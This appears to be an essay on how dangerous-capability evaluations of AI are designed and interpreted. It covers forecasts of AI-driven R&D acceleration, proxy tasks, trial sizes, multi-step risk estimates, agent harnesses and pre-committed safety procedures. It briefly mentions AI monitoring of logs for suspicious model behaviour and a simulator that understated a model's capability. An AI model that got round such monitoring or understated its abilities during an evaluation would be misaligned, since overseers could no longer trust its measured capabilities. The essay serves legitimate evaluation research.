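On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the report assessed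 a single model, while the S-1 statement was about where the research is heading.

Expectations are worth counting because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research that caused it. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. The evidence can also be too close to the threshold to show whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough for that difference to matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed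 the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectations. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

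A forecast is still enough reason to take precautions that would be useful anyway. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own staff and models. If the forecast is wrong, Anthropic will have built this system too early, which is a modest loss. But a company allowed to act on its own forecasts could also avoid precautions by forecasting no danger. If it published each forecast with a probability and a date, outsiders could see how accurate its forecasts are, even if the evidence stayed secret.

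### Safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so evaluators rely on proxy tasks, safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. When an AI system solves a proxy task, evaluators face the usual doubt about what success required and a second doubt about whether the dangerous task requires the same things.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating proxy tasks by testing how well they predict results on other tasks. Evaluators would describe each task by features such as the expertise, tools and time it needs, and use these to calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would then check that results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks before relying on the proxy for a dangerous task that is less similar.

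The proposal is vague about how good the predictions must be. The main text suggests, as an example, that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25 between the uplift on the proxy and on the task it represents, which would explain only 6%. A worked example gives two tasks a similarity of 0.78 and calculates an 88% chance that the proxy is valid, using this formula:

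P(valid) = 1 / [1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity)]

Vaccaro and colleagues invented the two constants for illustration, and real ones would have to come from data. With the invented constants, even a proxy with no similarity to the dangerous task would have a 68% chance of being valid.

The principle of testing proxies on safe tasks is better than the numbers. A proxy that cannot predict how people do on another safe task is unlikely to predict how they would do on a dangerous one. Success on safe tasks is weaker evidence that a proxy will work on a dangerous task, because the dangerous task may differ from all the safe ones in the same way. For example, a terrorist has to work in secret and without help from a supplier's customer service, while volunteers in a trial don't.

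Evaluations commonly use the ability to write a plan as a proxy for the ability to carry it out. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The Active Site trial found no clear effect on success in the laboratory, although anyone using the first result as a proxy would have expected a large one. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study.

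A proxy can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the third ABC-Bench task, agents programmed a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and a simulator checked the programs. Liu and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini-high program a real robot. A person told it where the materials were and passed on any error messages, but did not edit the programs. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments, a higher success rate than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept revising each program until the errors stopped. A system that succeeds only 40% of the time could still succeed three times out of three, but the results show that the simulated score was not an upper limit on what the model could do.

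### How large a trial has to be

A trial that finds no significant uplift does not show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which evaluators decide beforehand how much uplift would be dangerous and can call the model safe in this respect only if the data rule out that much uplift.

The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on how large an effect evaluators count as dangerous. Suppose about 6.6% of people complete a task without a model, as in the Active Site trial, and evaluators want a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect. They would need roughly 50 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying one. To detect a doubling, they would need more than 500 in each group, far more than most trials have.

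Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should reverse the usual priorities and worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. However, their recommended settings treat the two mistakes as equally bad, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the smallest effect of concern. This would improve on psychology studies, which commonly accept a 20% chance of missing an effect, but evaluators who take the argument seriously should allow a higher chance of a false alarm than of a miss.

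Their preferred measure, people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, also needs care. They treat a result of infinity, where nobody succeeds without the model, as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, this result can easily happen by chance. If 6.6% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 58% chance that nobody in a control group of eight will succeed.

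Reporting uplift as a ratio can also draw attention to the wrong users. Raising a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while raising a skilled group's chance from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of only 1.5, even though the skilled group gains 20 percentage points and the beginner gains 4. Chan and colleagues make the related point that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for states and other well-equipped groups. They recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user.

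### Testing each step on a path to harm

A dangerous project usually has many steps, and evaluators can test them one at a time. Liu and colleagues recommend this for biology, where tests might cover choosing an organism, obtaining a sample, ordering materials and running the laboratory equipment. Evaluators could then estimate a model's chance of completing the whole project and see which step is the main obstacle.

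If a project has five independent steps and the system succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). A report that the system "passes 60% of our tests" would sound much more alarming.

But the steps may not be independent, so the five separate scores are compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 60%. If the same ability decides success at every step, the users who get through the first step may get through all the others, and 60% of projects would succeed. If users who do well at one step tend to do badly at another, every project could fail.

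Retries can change the result even more. With up to three independent attempts at each step and a way to recognize failure, the chance of completing a step rises from 60% to about 94%, and the chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 72%. Undetected mistakes lower the chance of completing all five, because a design that passes the second step's scoring may contain a flaw that makes the fourth fail.

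Some experiments have found that AI systems can do individual steps of a task but struggle with the whole. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models could find and retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but struggled to design one from start to finish, for instance because they put the sequences in the wrong order. Evaluators should therefore run at least some steps together, passing the system's own output from one to the next, and should allow as many attempts as a real user could make.

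Evaluators need to state what they assume about the steps they did not test. ABC-Bench covers only three steps, and a capable programmer, human or machine, can do most of the work in them by writing code. Liu and colleagues call this the benchmark's most important limitation. It also affects their finding that every model beat the median human expert on each task it attempted. The experts, between 9 and 13 for each task, had to write programs for jobs they would normally do with a design tool or by hand, so the scores are better evidence about the models than about the gap between models and experts.

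### Whose harness to use

A dangerous-capability evaluation should give the model tools at least as good as those a likely attacker would have. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, at the end of 2024, the best available harnesses raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic harness. New models with a basic harness did not match the best agents of the previous generation. The gap later narrowed, possibly because scores were approaching the benchmark's maximum.

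People keep improving harnesses after a model's release, so a score from the week before release may be too low within months. Companies can allow for this by acting when a model gets close to a threshold, or by repeating the tests as better harnesses appear. A company can add safeguards later if it offers the model only through its own service, but it can't reverse a decision to let anyone download the model.

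If an agent uses an elaborate harness, part of its score may come from the work of the harness's designers, which weakens any claim that the model is general. For a question about harm, it matters only whether the attackers in question could build or obtain the harness. If experts wrote an attack plan into it, the result applies to a criminal group that employs such experts, but it is little evidence of what a lone beginner could do unless somebody publishes the harness.

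### Deciding beforehand what a pass will mean

People can always find a reason to reinterpret a test after a surprising result. A company that wants to release a model may decide that a test the model passed was too easy, and a critic may decide that one it failed was too hard. Evaluators can limit this by writing down in advance what they will conclude from each result and what they will do about it.

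Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to keep such promises. In 2023 the company committed to defining its fourth safety level before its models reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company released Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without publicly defining the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and referred to a later revision.

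In February 2026 the company went further and replaced a rule to stop training above a certain threshold, unless it could be certain of safety, with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author stresses that its views are not Anthropic's, replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

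The reply is accurate, but a promise that a company can revise whenever keeping it becomes expensive gives outsiders little to rely on. The critics have to accept that some rules become outdated. A threshold based on a test that every model now passes would restrict every model. Even a carefully written rule can need clarification. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify its definition of the AI-research threshold in April, less than six weeks after publishing it, because readers had found the wording unclear.

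Evaluators can avoid some of this by committing to a procedure in advance. They might commit to putting safeguards in place within a week if a model scores above 50% on an easy test. A named outside group would then run a harder test with the best available harness, and the safeguards would stay until that group found the model safe by a standard written beforehand. Evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy, but only before they see the new model's results. They should also specify in the procedure what a failure means, how many attempts the model gets, and how each kind of cheating will count.

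Publishing such a plan in full could show would-be attackers which steps matter most, or let developers train their models on the test. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, keep the plans in a restricted register and have independent experts review the methods before the tests begin. Approved auditors could then check whether a company responded to a pass as it had said it would.
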